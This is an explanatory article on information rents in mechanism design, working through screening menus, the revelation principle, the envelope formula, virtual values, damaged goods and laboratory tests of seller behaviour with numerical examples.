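# Information rents: why a seller leaves some buyers with private types better off than if they had not bought

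## What is a private type, and what does a seller who cannot see it have to respect?

An information rent is the gain a seller leaves to a buyer because the buyer knows more than the seller about what the good is worth to them. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules of a sale, tax or auction when the people acting under them have private information. An airline, for example, cannot tell how much a trip is worth to each passenger. If it sells a cheap fare to people who would otherwise stay at home, travellers who would have paid far more can buy that fare too. The airline can then sell those travellers a more expensive ticket only if it leaves them at least as well off as the cheap fare would.

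### The setting

The standard model has one seller and many possible buyers. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) sets it up for a firm with a product line. Each buyer wants one unit of the product. The unit can have any quality q, which costs the seller C(q) to make, and each further step of quality costs more than the one before. Buyers differ only in θ (theta), the amount of money that one more unit of quality is worth to them. θ is called the buyer's private type because the buyer knows it and the seller does not. The seller does know how types are distributed in the population, for instance that a third of buyers have a θ of 30, and so can calculate the average profit from any offer without knowing any particular buyer's type.

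A buyer of type θ who gets quality q at price p has a payoff of θq − p. This payoff is linear in money, so a dollar off the price is worth a dollar to every buyer. Mussa and Rosen justify this by supposing that people spend only a small part of their budget on the good. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, also assume payoffs are linear in money in their study of quantity discounts. Under this assumption, the price of a given sale doesn't change the total surplus, θq − C(q), only how the buyer and seller divide it.

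The seller offers a menu of qualities, each with a price, and every buyer chooses from the same menu. A buyer can also decline everything, and what they get in that case is their outside option. Maskin and Riley require every menu to include the choice of buying nothing and paying nothing, so declining is worth zero to every buyer. This assumption is convenient, but it is wrong in the many markets where the buyers who value the product most also have the best alternatives to it.

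### A seller who can see types

Suppose that quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make and that buyers come in two types, θ = 20 and θ = 30. For a buyer of type 20, the surplus, 20q − q²/2, is largest at a quality of 20, where a little more quality would cost as much to make as it is worth to the buyer. Economists call this the efficient quality for that type, and it is worth $400 to the buyer and costs $200 to make. For type 30, the efficient quality is 30, which is worth $900 and costs $450.

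Suppose a seller sees each buyer's type and can refuse to sell them anything except the item chosen for them. The seller offers quality 20 to the first buyer for $400 and quality 30 to the second for $900, and earns $200 on the first sale and $450 on the second. The seller cannot earn more, because each price is the most that buyer would pay for that quality, and no other quality would create a larger surplus. Each buyer ends up exactly as well off as with their outside option. This outcome, in which trade is efficient and no type keeps any surplus, is called full extraction.

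Mussa and Rosen call such a seller a perfectly discriminating monopolist and observe that it sells the same qualities as a competitive market would, at much higher prices. In this benchmark, every trade that produces a gain takes place, and the seller keeps the whole gain.

### The participation constraint and the incentive constraint

A seller who cannot see types has to post the menu and let buyers choose. Write q(θ) and p(θ) for the quality and price that the seller has in mind for type θ. The participation constraint is the condition that a buyer does at least as well by accepting as with the outside option. In symbols, for every type θ:

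θ q(θ) − p(θ) ≥ 0

The incentive constraint is the condition that a buyer does at least as well with the item for their own type as with the item for any other type. For every type θ and every other type θ′:

θ q(θ) − p(θ) ≥ θ q(θ′) − p(θ′)

The quality and price on the right-hand side are those meant for type θ′, but the multiplier is still θ, because a buyer who poses as another type still values quality according to their own type. With ten types there are ten participation constraints and ninety incentive constraints.

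The benchmark prices satisfy every participation constraint, leaving each buyer with zero surplus. But they violate an incentive constraint, because a buyer of type 30 who takes the $400 item gets a surplus of 600 − 400 = $200.

Both conditions use the phrase "at least as well", so by convention an indifferent buyer does what the seller prefers. This convention matters little, because a seller worried about ties can lower the price by a cent. Mussa and Rosen accordingly have their discriminating monopolist charge just under the buyer's full value.

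### Why truthful buyers are enough

The seller must respect the incentive constraints under any selling procedure, whether posting a menu, haggling, holding several rounds of offers, selling lottery tickets for the product, or asking buyers to fill in a questionnaire. This follows from the revelation principle, which states that the seller can get the outcome of any procedure from one in which buyers simply report their type and have no reason to lie.

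The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel, gives a short proof that a seller can reproduce the settled results of any selling procedure by asking buyers for their types. Results are settled when no buyer can gain by changing their own behaviour. A buyer of type θ then takes some action m(θ) and receives some product and some bill. The seller can replace this procedure with a clerk who asks each buyer for their type and does on their behalf whatever that type used to do. A buyer who truthfully reports θ gets the result of m(θ), as before. A buyer who falsely reports θ′ gets the result of m(θ′), but they could have chosen m(θ′) under the old procedure and would not have gained by it, so lying brings no gain either. Myerson (2007), in his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design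 in Economic Theory*, summarises the argument as "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

The outcome of every selling procedure therefore satisfies the incentive constraints. To find the best procedure, the seller need only search among lists that satisfy these constraints and give one quality and price for each type. Maskin and Riley note that their lists already cover procedures with many rounds of moves, provided that the buyer and seller care only about the final quantity and payment. So if the seller must leave a buyer $200 to satisfy the constraints, no other selling procedure can recover it. Although a customer in a shop doesn't report a type to anyone, this is why economists describe the seller's problem as keeping buyers truthful.

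The clerk who takes buyers' reports of their types is a device for calculation. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, such direct reporting schemes are rare in practice, and indirect ones are economically more interesting once the direct one has been solved. Here it is easy to convert one into the other. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, turns a payment schedule into one quantity and one payment for each type. A seller can reverse this step by removing the types, posting the remaining pairs as a price list, and letting people choose. The incentive constraints guarantee that each buyer picks the pair meant for their own type.

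Myerson shows how much the constraints rule out with an example in which both sides have a private type. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $100 or $20 to the only possible buyer, and each side thinks the other's two types are equally likely. A mediator proposes to ask both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, set the price halfway between them. An owner with a value of $0 who reports it truthfully will sell for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an expected profit of $30. If the same owner claims a value of $80, only the buyer with a value of $100 will buy, but the price will be $90, so the expected profit is $45. The owner therefore lies, and the plan breaks down.

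Myerson then looks for a plan that treats the two sides alike, meets both kinds of constraint and makes trade as likely as possible. Under the best such plan, an eager party and a reluctant one trade only five times in six. Overall, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the two sides could both gain from a deal but leave without one. By the revelation principle, no way of bargaining that treats the two sides alike can lower that figure.

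The argument depends on commitment. The clerk has to carry out the promised action after hearing the report, and the seller has to announce the menu and then stick to it. A buyer who picks the high-quality item reveals that their θ is 30, and a seller free to revise the price would then want to charge the full $900. Buyers who see this coming will not pick the item. Holmstrom likewise notes that without commitment it would be hard to get people to reveal their types. The assumption seems mild for a shop with posted prices and thousands of customers, but it is much harder to believe when the same two parties deal with each other year after year. The Academy's survey mentions a separate line of work, from the mid-1980s on, about the "ratchet effect" that appears when information comes out gradually.

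The revelation principle also does not guarantee that truthful reporting is the only equilibrium of the clerk's scheme. There may be others in which buyers coordinate on behaviour that is worse for the seller. With a single buyer choosing from a menu, this problem arises only when the buyer is indifferent between options, and the seller can break such ties by taking a cent off the price. It becomes serious in auctions and other settings where one buyer's best choice depends on what the others do.

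### What counts as an information rent

Call U(θ) the gain of a buyer of type θ over the outside option, under the menu that the seller chooses without seeing types:

U(θ) = θ q(θ) − p(θ)

The participation constraint is then U(θ) ≥ 0. If the same seller could see types, she would leave every buyer with zero, so all of U(θ) exists because the type is private, and it is called the information rent of type θ. If a seller who could see types would still leave the buyer something, perhaps because the buyer bargains hard, only the amount above that would be an information rent. "Rent" has its older economic sense here, a payment beyond what is needed to get someone to take part.

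Consumer surplus under competition, like an information rent, is value minus price, but it has a different cause. In Mussa and Rosen's competitive market, free entry pushes the price of every quality down to its cost. The buyer of type 20 pays $200 for something worth $400, the buyer of type 30 pays $450 for something worth $900, and buyers keep the entire surplus. One can tell the two apart by supposing that sellers could see every buyer's type. A monopolist would then take the buyers' whole gain, but buyers in a competitive market would keep theirs, because a rival would undercut any seller who charged more than cost.

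Mussa and Rosen show that every buyer who would gain under competition gains less under monopoly, and that the shortfall is largest for the buyers with the strongest taste for quality. A monopolist's buyers may therefore keep an information rent and still be much worse off than they would be if sellers competed for them.

### Where the problem comes from

The first full treatment was about taxes. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, found "virtually no relevant economic theory to appeal to" on how steeply a government should tax high incomes. In his model people differ in skill, meaning how much labour an hour of their time provides. The government knows how skill is distributed but ties the tax to income alone. Mirrlees considers alternatives such as apparent IQ, degrees and address, but judges income the most reliable sign of what someone could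 earn. Each person decides how much to work given the tax schedule, so a skilled person can always work less and take home what a less skilled person does. A tax that ignored this and tried to equalise everyone completely would remove the reason to do unpleasant work.

Mirrlees's model includes the full incentive constraint but no participation constraint, because he assumes that nobody can emigrate, an assumption he says "one would rather not make". His designer also maximises the population's welfare, whereas a monopolist maximises profit.

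Mussa and Rosen, who cite Mirrlees's paper as related to their own problem, applied the question to a firm whose customers are free not to buy. Like Mirrlees, they let people choose from a schedule and worked out what the schedule must look like. This leads to the same inequalities as the revelation principle, which they did not use. Allan Gibbard had published a first version of the principle in 1973, and over the following years several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to people who are unsure of one another's types.

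Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, then applied it to a case with the roles reversed. The designer is a public regulator, and the firm's private type is its cost. The regulator sets prices and subsidies according to the cost the firm reports, and must ensure that the firm neither makes a loss nor has an incentive to misstate its cost. According to the Academy, earlier theories of regulation had imposed rules on the regulator, such as a guaranteed return above the market rate, without deriving them.

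By 1984, Maskin and Riley could treat income taxation, quality pricing, quantity discounts and the regulation of a firm with unknown costs as the same kind of problem. Baron and Myerson's model of the regulation problem is still a common starting point. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, remove the subsidies and find conditions under which a simple price cap is the best the regulator can do. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop the assumption that the regulator knows how types are distributed, and look for a policy that works fairly well whatever the firm's type.

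## Why can the seller not charge every buyer what the product is worth to them?

Two types of buyer are enough to show why. Quality q still costs q²/2 dollars to make, but half the buyers now have a θ of 3 and the other half have a θ of 4.

A seller who can see each buyer's type sells them the efficient quality at a price equal to its full value to them. Type 3 pays $9 for quality 3, which costs $4.50 to make, and type 4 pays $16 for quality 4, which costs $8. The seller earns $4.50 on each type 3 buyer and $8 on each type 4 buyer, an average of $6.25 because half the buyers are of each type.

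### Five ways to sell to the same buyers

Suppose the seller cannot see types and offers both items to every buyer. As in the earlier example, the keener type-4 buyers prefer the cheaper item, which gives each of them a gain of $12 − $9 = $3. Everyone therefore buys the $9 item, and the average profit falls to $4.50. Caillaud (2017) notes in *Principal*, a set of lecture slides that uses the same kind of buyer, that a seller with only one item that both types buy cannot do better than this.

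The seller can win type 4 back by cutting the price of the quality-4 item to $13. Type 4 then gains $3 from it, the same as from the cheaper item, and buys it. The seller earns $5 on each of these sales, and the average profit is $4.75. Both types now get their efficient quality, but the seller has to give each type 4 buyer a $3 discount to keep them from taking the cheaper item.

The seller could also give type 4 the same $3 gain by raising quality, but that would cost more than a discount, because beyond quality 4 another unit of quality costs more to make than it is worth to the buyer. If the price stayed at $16, the seller would have to raise quality to 4.75, and the profit on that sale would be about $4.72 instead of $5. Aalto University's *Notes on the Economics of Information* (2024) compare the same two options for types 1 and 3 and find that the discount is always better.

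The best menu has quality 2 at $6 and quality 4 at $14. Type 3 buys the cheaper item at its full value and gains nothing. Type 4 buys the better item and gains 16 − 14 = $2, the same as the 8 − 6 = $2 it would gain from the cheaper one. The seller earns $4 on type 3 and $6 on type 4, an average of $5.

The seller could also exclude type 3 and sell only quality 4 at $16. This earns $8 each from half of the buyers, or $4 per buyer on average.

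| What the seller does | Type 3 buys | Type 4 buys | Type 4's gain | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees types and restricts each to one item | quality 3 at $9 | quality 4 at $16 | $0 | $6.25 |
| Lets buyers choose between those two items | quality 3 at $9 | quality 3 at $9 | $3 | $4.50 |
| Discounts the better item | quality 3 at $9 | quality 4 at $13 | $3 | $4.75 |
| Also makes the cheap item worse | quality 2 at $6 | quality 4 at $14 | $2 | $5.00 |
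| Sells only the better item | nothing | quality 4 at $16 | $0 | $4.00 |

### Which constraints bind

To see that no other menu earns more than $5, write q_L and p_L for the quality and price meant for type 3 (the low type), and q_H and p_H for those meant for type 4 (the high type). The menu has to satisfy four constraints:

- Type 3's participation constraint: 3q_L − p_L ≥ 0
- Type 4's participation constraint: 4q_H − p_H ≥ 0
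- Type 3's incentive constraint: 3q_L − p_L ≥ 3q_H − p_H
- Type 4's incentive constraint: 4q_H − p_H ≥ 4q_L − p_L

A constraint binds if it holds with equality at the seller's best menu and the seller could earn more without it. Only two of the four constraints bind here, and Caillaud shows that the same is true for any two types.

The seller can ignore type 4's participation constraint because it follows from type 4's incentive constraint and type 3's participation constraint. Under the incentive constraint, type 4 gains at least 4q_L − p_L. This is at least 3q_L − p_L, because type 4 values any quality at least as much as type 3 does. Type 3's participation constraint requires 3q_L − p_L to be at least zero, so type 4's gain is also at least zero.

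Type 4's incentive constraint binds. If type 4 strictly preferred their own item to the others, the seller could raise that item's price slightly without losing them, and type 3 would want it even less.

Type 3's participation constraint binds too. If type 3 kept some gain, the seller could earn more by raising both prices by the same small amount, which would leave each buyer's comparison between the two items unchanged. So p_L = 3q_L, and type 3 gains nothing from buying.

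Type 3's incentive constraint also holds as long as q_H is at least as large as q_L. Because type 4 is indifferent between the items, the price difference between them is 4(q_H − q_L). Type 3 values the extra quality at only 3(q_H − q_L), so type 3 gains nothing by switching to the high-quality item. Every menu that satisfies both incentive constraints has q_H ≥ q_L, because adding the two constraints gives (4 − 3)(q_H − q_L) ≥ 0.

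The two binding constraints determine what type 4 keeps:

4q_H − p_H = 4q_L − p_L = 4q_L − 3q_L = (4 − 3)q_L

The information rent is the difference between the types multiplied by the quality sold to the low type, so it doesn't depend on the quality sold to type 4, the high type. Maskin and Riley show that with many ordered types, the binding incentive constraint for each type is the one that stops it from choosing the product meant for the next type down.

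### Why the seller makes the cheap item worse

Putting these prices into the seller's average profit gives:

½(4q_H − q_H²/2 − q_L) + ½(3q_L − q_L²/2)

The high quality q_H appears only in 4q_H − q_H²/2, the surplus from trade with type 4, which is largest at q_H = 4. The seller therefore sells type 4 the efficient quality, a result economists call "no distortion at the top". The low quality q_L affects both the surplus from trade with type 3 and the rent that type 4 keeps. With q_H = 4, average profit is 4 + q_L − q_L²/4, which is largest at q_L = 2, where it equals $5.

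The seller can also start from the menu that keeps both qualities efficient and cut the cheap item's quality from 3 to 2.9. Its price has to fall by 30 cents, but it costs 29.5 cents less to make, so the seller loses half a cent on each type-3 buyer. Type 4 would now gain 10 cents less from buying the cheap item, so the seller can raise the price of the better item from $13 to $13.10. Mussa and Rosen base their argument on this comparison, as do Maskin and Riley. Close to the efficient quality, a small cut loses almost nothing on the low type, while the gain on the high type is proportional to the cut, so some cut always raises profit.

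Each further cut loses the seller more on type-3 buyers than the last. Going from 2.1 to 2.0 loses 9.5 cents on each type-3 buyer, and going from 2.0 to 1.9 loses 10.5 cents. Each of these cuts gains 10 cents on each type-4 buyer, so with equal numbers of both types, the seller stops at 2.

This seller earns $1.25 less per buyer than one who sees types. On average, $1 of that goes to buyers as rent, since half of them keep $2. The other 25 cents is surplus lost because type 3 receives too little quality. At quality 2, type 3 would pay about $3 per unit for slightly more quality, which would cost the seller only about $2 per unit to provide. The seller does not raise the quality because each unit added to the lower-priced item also adds $1 to the rent of each type-4 buyer. Carrasco (2025), in *Pricing and Selection of Second-Degree Price Discrimination Menus*, treats the rent as a variable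 cost that a monopolist weighs against the gains from production.

Mussa and Rosen describe the rent as an external effect that runs only from buyers with a weak taste for quality to buyers with a strong one. In the textbook case of a monopolist with two linked markets, each price affects sales in the other market, so the monopolist has to set both prices together. Here, by contrast, the quality for type 4 does not depend on what type 3 gets.

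The same reasoning applies to quantity. Maskin and Riley consider a seller with a constant cost per unit and customers who want different amounts. The seller offers packages of different sizes. Heavy users get the efficient amount at a price that leaves them a rent, while light users get a package so small that one more unit would be worth more to them than it costs to make. Maskin and Riley point out that the model also fits an employer with market power who cannot see each worker's cost of producing. Workers with low costs keep the rent, and the employer asks the others to produce too little.

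### When the seller drops the low type

How far the seller cuts the cheap item depends on how many buyers of each type there are. If a share f of buyers is type 4, the seller chooses

q_L = 3 − f/(1 − f)

and type 4's rent in dollars is the same number. When one buyer in ten is type 4, the cheap item has a quality of about 2.9, so each of these rare buyers keeps almost the full $3. The quality falls to 2 when half of the buyers are type 4, to 1 when two thirds are, and to zero when three quarters are.

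Once three-quarters of buyers are type 4, the seller serves only them, at $16 for quality 4, and their rent disappears. The seller still cannot tell the types apart, but a type-4 buyer gains nothing by claiming to be type 3 because there is no longer a cheaper item to buy. With this cost function, the cut-off share of high-type buyers is the low type divided by the high type. In the Aalto notes, where the types are 1 and 3, the seller stops serving the low type once a third of buyers are of the high type.

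The seller drops type 3 sooner if declining is worth something to everyone. Suppose every buyer, of either type, has an outside option worth u dollars. Each price then has to fall by u. With equal numbers of both types, selling the cheap item to a type-3 buyer creates $4 of surplus but costs $2 in rent to a type-4 buyer, so it is worth $2 to the seller before allowing for u. Once u exceeds $2, the seller stops serving type 3. A seller who could see types would go on serving type 3 until u reached $4.50. Caillaud calls exclusion of this kind an extreme form of inefficiency at the bottom. (If the outside option is worth more to some types than to others, the pattern of binding constraints can change as well.)

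### Paying to make a product worse

In the model so far, a worse item costs less to make, but some firms have spent money to lower quality. University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes how IBM released a lower-priced laser printer in 1990 that was 50 percent slower than the original. PC Magazine found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the lower-priced one down. IBM sold the slow printer to low-end customers without drawing high-end customers away from the original.

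Deneckere and McAfee (1996) observe in *Damaged Goods*, the article that gave the practice its name, that the practice can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This happens in the example above if the seller would otherwise sell only to type 4. Adding the quality-2 item then raises the average profit from $4 to $5 and gives each type-4 buyer $2, while type 3 is no worse off. But each type-4 buyer is a dollar worse off than under a menu that keeps both qualities efficient.

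*Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007) shows that selling a damaged version of a product is unprofitable when it is worth the same proportion of the full version to every buyer. Suppose a computer program costs nothing to copy and is worth $12 to half of its buyers and $16 to the rest, and a stripped version is worth half as much to each. The seller can charge $6 for the stripped version, but must then lower the price of the full version to $14 to keep the $16 buyers from switching, and earns an average of $10 per buyer. Selling the full version to everyone at $12 earns $12 per buyer. Since IBM's slow printer was no cheaper to build, theory suggests that slowness reduced the printer's value by a larger share for high-end customers than for low-end ones.

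### What sellers do in a laboratory

Researchers, like sellers, can rarely see a buyer's type outside the laboratory, so the theory is hard to test on market data. Hoppe and Schmitz (2015), in *Do sellers offer menus of contracts to separate buyer types?*, tested it with 954 students at the University of Cologne, each of whom took part in only one round. In the main version, a seller met one anonymous buyer and could offer good A, good B or both, at any prices. Neither good cost anything to make. Half of the buyers valued A at 100 points and B at 40, while the other half valued A at 40 and B at 30. Sellers knew these values and the odds but not which type of buyer they faced. Each point was worth 12 euro cents. Hoppe and Schmitz's 2013 discussion paper of the same title describes the experiment in full.

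B was worth three quarters as much as A to a low-value buyer, but only two fifths as much to a high-value buyer. Because of this gap, the seller should offer both. The seller can charge 30 for B, its full value to the low-value buyer. A high-value buyer could gain 10 by buying B at that price, so the seller has to charge 90 for A instead of 100. This menu earns the seller 60 points on average, compared with 50 from selling only A at 100 and 40 from selling A to everyone at 40.

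Of 104 sellers, 74 offered both goods, and 66 of these set prices at which each type of buyer would do best to buy the good meant for it. Of the 52 high-value buyers, 42 bought A. Among the 52 low-value buyers, 25 bought B, 6 bought A and 21 bought nothing.

Prices were far below the prediction, however. Sellers who offered both goods charged an average of 58 for A and 23 for B, and the most common offer was 70 for A and 20 for B. Hoppe and Schmitz wanted to find out whether sellers had failed to work out the best prices, so they ran a version in which a computer played the buyer. The sellers knew that the computer would always take whichever option paid it most.

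| | Prediction | Human buyers | Computer buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers offering both goods | all | 71% | 75% |
| Average price of A when both are on offer | 90 | 58 | 79 |
| Average price of B when both are on offer | 30 | 23 | 31 |
| High-value buyer's average gain | 10 | 39 | 27 |
| Seller's average profit | 60 | 30 | 45 |

With computer buyers, 33 of the 72 menus came within two points of the predicted prices, compared with one menu when the buyers were people. Many sellers could evidently solve the problem but expected people to reject a stingy offer, as they do in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Human buyers were only mildly reluctant to accept such offers here, and about 85 percent of their decisions across the experiment were consistent with caring only about their own points.

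Part of the 39 points that high-value buyers kept came from sellers' caution rather than an information rent. When another group of sellers played the same game but could see the buyer's type, high-value buyers still kept 30 points on average. The difference is about 10 points, as the theory predicts, though this close a match may be partly luck. In a second set of rounds, A was worth 70 to low-value buyers, and theory says that the seller should sell A to everyone at 70, which gives high-value buyers a rent of 30 points. Most sellers did offer only A, but the same subtraction gives a rent of about 15, largely because sellers who could see a high-value buyer charged 68 on average instead of 100.

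The prediction about efficiency held up better when A was worth 40 to low-value buyers. In that case, hiding a buyer's type made no significant difference to the total surplus from trade with high-value buyers (87 points against 85) and cut the surplus from trade with low-value buyers from 28 points to 19. When A was worth 70 to low-value buyers, hiding the type raised the surplus from trade with high-value buyers from 79 points to 93, which is impossible under the standard theory. Sellers who could see that a buyer valued A at 100 often asked for more than 70, and several of those buyers refused.

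In a later experiment, Mimra and Waibel (2021), in *Contracting Environments and Efficiency in Markets with Hidden Information*, tested whether sellers drop low-value buyers when that is the most profitable choice. Students in Zurich played 16 rounds with three goods, at values and costs for which a monopolist does best to sell only the top good to high-value buyers. Sellers left low-value buyers without an acceptable offer in only 28 percent of cases. They had little to gain from dropping these buyers, which would have earned an average of 30 points, against 27.5 for a menu that served both types. Mimra and Waibel add that a cautious seller may prefer a menu that is likely to bring in some profit whichever buyer turns up. When several sellers competed for the same buyers, low-value buyers always had an acceptable offer, and 96 percent of their purchases were of the good that was efficient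 for them.

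## How large is the rent, and what determines it?

With two types, the high type's rent is the gap between the types multiplied by the quality that the low type buys. With many types, a buyer's rent is the sum of such products over every gap between neighboring types, from the lowest type up to the buyer's own.

### Adding up the rent

A buyer's type, v, is the value they put on one unit, and q(v) is the amount that type v gets. The amount can be a quality, a quantity or, when the seller has a single object, the probability of getting it. Suppose that types form a continuous range starting at a lowest type a, and compare type v with a slightly higher type v + δ.

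If the higher type posed as the lower one, it would get the lower type's gain plus an extra δ on each of q(v) units. The menu therefore has to leave it at least U(v) + δq(v). If the lower type posed as the higher one, it would get U(v + δ) minus δ on each of q(v + δ) units, and this must not exceed U(v). Together, the two constraints give

δ q(v) ≤ U(v + δ) − U(v) ≤ δ q(v + δ)

As δ shrinks, the two bounds close in on each other, so each small step up in type adds q(v) times the length of the step to the rent. Adding up the steps from the bottom gives the envelope formula:

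U(v) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵛ q(x) dx

A type's rent equals the lowest type's rent plus the sum of the amounts sold to all lower types. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, derives this formula and proves a converse, that if the amount sold never falls as the type rises and rents follow the formula, the menu satisfies every incentive constraint.

Suppose quality q still costs the seller q²/2 dollars to make, but buyers' types are now spread evenly between 3 and 4. If the seller gives every type its efficient quality, q(v) = v, and charges type 3 its full value, then type 4 keeps a rent of $3.50 and type 3.5 keeps about $1.63.

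### Same allocation, same rents

A buyer's average payment is the value of what they get minus the rent they keep, or v q(v) − U(v). Once the seller has chosen how much each type gets and how much the lowest type gains, the envelope formula determines every other type's rent, and therefore every type's average payment. Two selling procedures that match on both choices leave buyers the same rents and earn the same profit, even if their rules differ. Myerson calls this the revenue-equivalence theorem.

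Auctions are the best-known case. Suppose two bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each bidder does best to bid their true value if the winner pays the loser's bid, and in equilibrium bids half their value if the winner pays their own bid. In both auctions, the seller collects 1/3 on average, and a bidder with value v wins with probability v and pays v/2 on average after winning. The bidder's expected gain is therefore v²/2, which is what the formula gives when q(x) = x.

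A seller who wants to leave less rent therefore has to change who gets what. The theorem assumes that bidders care only about their average gain and that their values are independent. Myerson gives an example with correlated values in which the seller captures the whole surplus.

### The virtual value

Let F(v) be the share of buyers with a type of v or less, and f(v) the density, meaning how thickly buyers cluster around v. Suppose that the seller gives one more unit to every type between v and v + δ. About f(v)δ buyers receive it. By the envelope formula, every buyer above them, a share 1 − F(v) of the population, keeps an extra δ in rent. The seller therefore concedes (1 − F(v))/f(v) dollars of rent for each extra unit sold to type v. Subtracting this from the buyer's own value gives the virtual value:

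φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

The seller's average profit is the average of φ(v)q(v) − C(q(v)) over all types, minus the lowest type's gain. The seller therefore chooses qualities as if it could see each buyer's type and the buyer's value were φ(v) instead of v. The highest type has no buyers above it, so its virtual value equals its value and its quality is not distorted. For lower types, quality falls further below the efficient level when there are more buyers above them and fewer at their own level. The two-type menu follows the same rule, since its low quality of 3 − f/(1 − f), where f is here the share of high types, is the low type's virtual value.

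With types spread evenly between 3 and 4, 1 − F(v) is 4 − v and the density is 1, so the virtual value is 2v − 4. The seller's profit is highest when each type's quality equals its virtual value, because the cost of one more unit of quality is q. Type 3 gets quality 2 for $6, type 4 gets quality 4 for $13, and the types in between get intermediate qualities at intermediate prices. Type 4's rent is now $3. On average, the seller earns about $4.67 per buyer, buyers keep $1.33, and 17 cents of surplus is lost because every type below 4 gets less than the efficient quality. Making every quality efficient would raise the average rent to $1.67 and cut profit to $4.50.

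### One object, one price

Suppose a seller has a single object that costs nothing, and the buyer's value v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The virtual value, v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1, is negative when v is below 1/2. For example, selling to a buyer with a value of 0.4 would create 0.4 of surplus but require the seller to leave 0.6 in rent to buyers with higher values. The seller therefore charges 1/2 and sells only to buyers with values above that.

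Half of all buyers pay 1/2, so the seller earns an average of 1/4 per buyer. A buyer with value v above 1/2 keeps v − 1/2, which averages 1/8 over all buyers, including those who do not buy. Buyers with values below 1/2 do not get the object, even though providing it would cost nothing, and this loses another 1/8 on average. The three amounts sum to 1/2, the average buyer's value, and a seller who could see types would earn all of it.

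Myerson works through the same case with values from 0 to 100, where the price is 50 and expected revenue is 25. He notes that an efficient seller would have to give the object to any buyer with a positive value, so no buyer would admit to more than a tiny value and revenue would be zero. The revenue-maximizing auction has a minimum price of 50 for any number of such bidders, so with three bidders the seller fails to sell one time in eight.

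*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) shows that haggling earns a seller no more than the best single take-it-or-leave-it price, even if the seller can commit to any bargaining plan, including random ones. Suppose that buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the seller asks 0.6 and, if the buyer refuses, offers 0.4 half of the time. A buyer with a value of 0.7 refuses the first price, because accepting it gains 0.1 and refusing gains 0.15 on average. Only buyers with values above 0.8 accept it. Average revenue is 0.20, against 0.25 from a fixed price of 0.5. The second offer brings in revenue from some buyers who would never have paid 0.6, but it loses more because buyers with values between 0.6 and 0.8 wait for it.

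Under any plan, a buyer's chance of getting the object rises with their value, and the seller could produce the same chances by drawing a price at random and sticking to it. In the example, a coin toss between prices of 0.4 and 0.8 does this and also earns 0.20. By revenue equivalence, every haggling plan therefore earns an average of what fixed prices would earn, which cannot exceed what the best fixed price earns. A seller with rising costs of quality does offer a menu, because lower quality then reduces costs as well as rent.

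In Riley and Zeckhauser's model, the seller can also turn a buyer away and pay to bring in another. With values between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.01 per new buyer, the best price is about 0.5 for the last buyer but approaches 0.9 when many remain, so a seller with good alternatives leaves each buyer a much smaller rent. Going back to a buyer who has already refused can raise the seller's profit when the pool of buyers is small.

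The result also assumes that buyers do not mind risk. *When to Haggle* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2001) shows that a seller facing risk-averse buyers can gain by making an offer and, if the buyer rejects it, making another only some of the time. Buyers who value the good highly will pay more to avoid the risk of going without it.

### What single-crossing and regularity contribute

In all these examples, a buyer with a higher type puts a higher value on every increase in the amount. Economists call this property single-crossing, because the indifference curves of any two types, drawn against price and quantity, cross at most once. Rochet and Stole explain in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening* that under single-crossing, if no type wants to pose as its neighbour, no type wants to pose as any other. With ten types, the seller then has to consider only nine of the ninety incentive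 constraints, one between each type and the next one down.

Regularity is a condition on the distribution of types, not on tastes. It requires the virtual value to rise with the type. The seller can then pick the best amount for each type separately, and higher types will get more, as the incentive constraints require. The even distribution is regular. A distribution is not regular if, for example, 80 percent of buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1/2 and the other 20 percent have values spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. The virtual value is then 0.375 just below 1/2, where buyers are plentiful, and drops to 0 just above it, where they are scarce.

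A seller with costs of q²/2 would like to give a buyer whose value is just above 1/2 less quality than one whose value is just below, but the higher-value buyer would then pose as the lower-value one. Myerson's solution averages the virtual values over a range of types, so every buyer with a value between about 0.44 and 0.63 gets the same quality of 0.25. Riley and Zeckhauser's result that a fixed price is optimal doesn't require regularity, but without it the virtual value may cross the seller's cost at several prices, which the seller then has to compare.

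### When buyers differ in several ways

Real buyers can rarely be ranked from least to most keen. One television viewer may want sport and another films. Rochet and Stole use a model with two goods that cost nothing to make and two types of buyer who value them differently. A buyer who puts values θ_A and θ_B on the first unit of goods A and B gets θ_A q_A − q_A²/2 + θ_B q_B − q_B²/2 from a bundle (q_A, q_B), so the efficient bundle is (θ_A, θ_B). Three examples, each with equal numbers of the two types, illustrate the patterns Rochet and Stole find.

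| Tastes of type 1 and type 2 for goods A and B | Best bundle for type 1 | Type 2's rent |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) and (4, 4) | (2, 2), too little of both | 4 |
| (4, 1) and (1, 5) | (4, 1), efficient | 0 |
| (4, 2) and (3, 5) | (4.2, 1.4), too much A and too little B | 0 |

In the top row, type 2 values both goods more, and the seller offers the two-type menu for each good. In the middle row, each type values the other's bundle so little that neither would gain by buying it, so the seller extracts all the surplus. In the bottom row, type 2 would gain 2 by buying type 1's efficient bundle at its full price of 10. The seller prevents this by shifting type 1's bundle towards good A, which type 2 likes less. This loses only 0.2 of surplus on type 1 and saves the whole rent of 2 on type 2. A buyer can therefore get a distorted product even though nobody keeps a rent, and here type 1 gets more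 of good A than is efficient.

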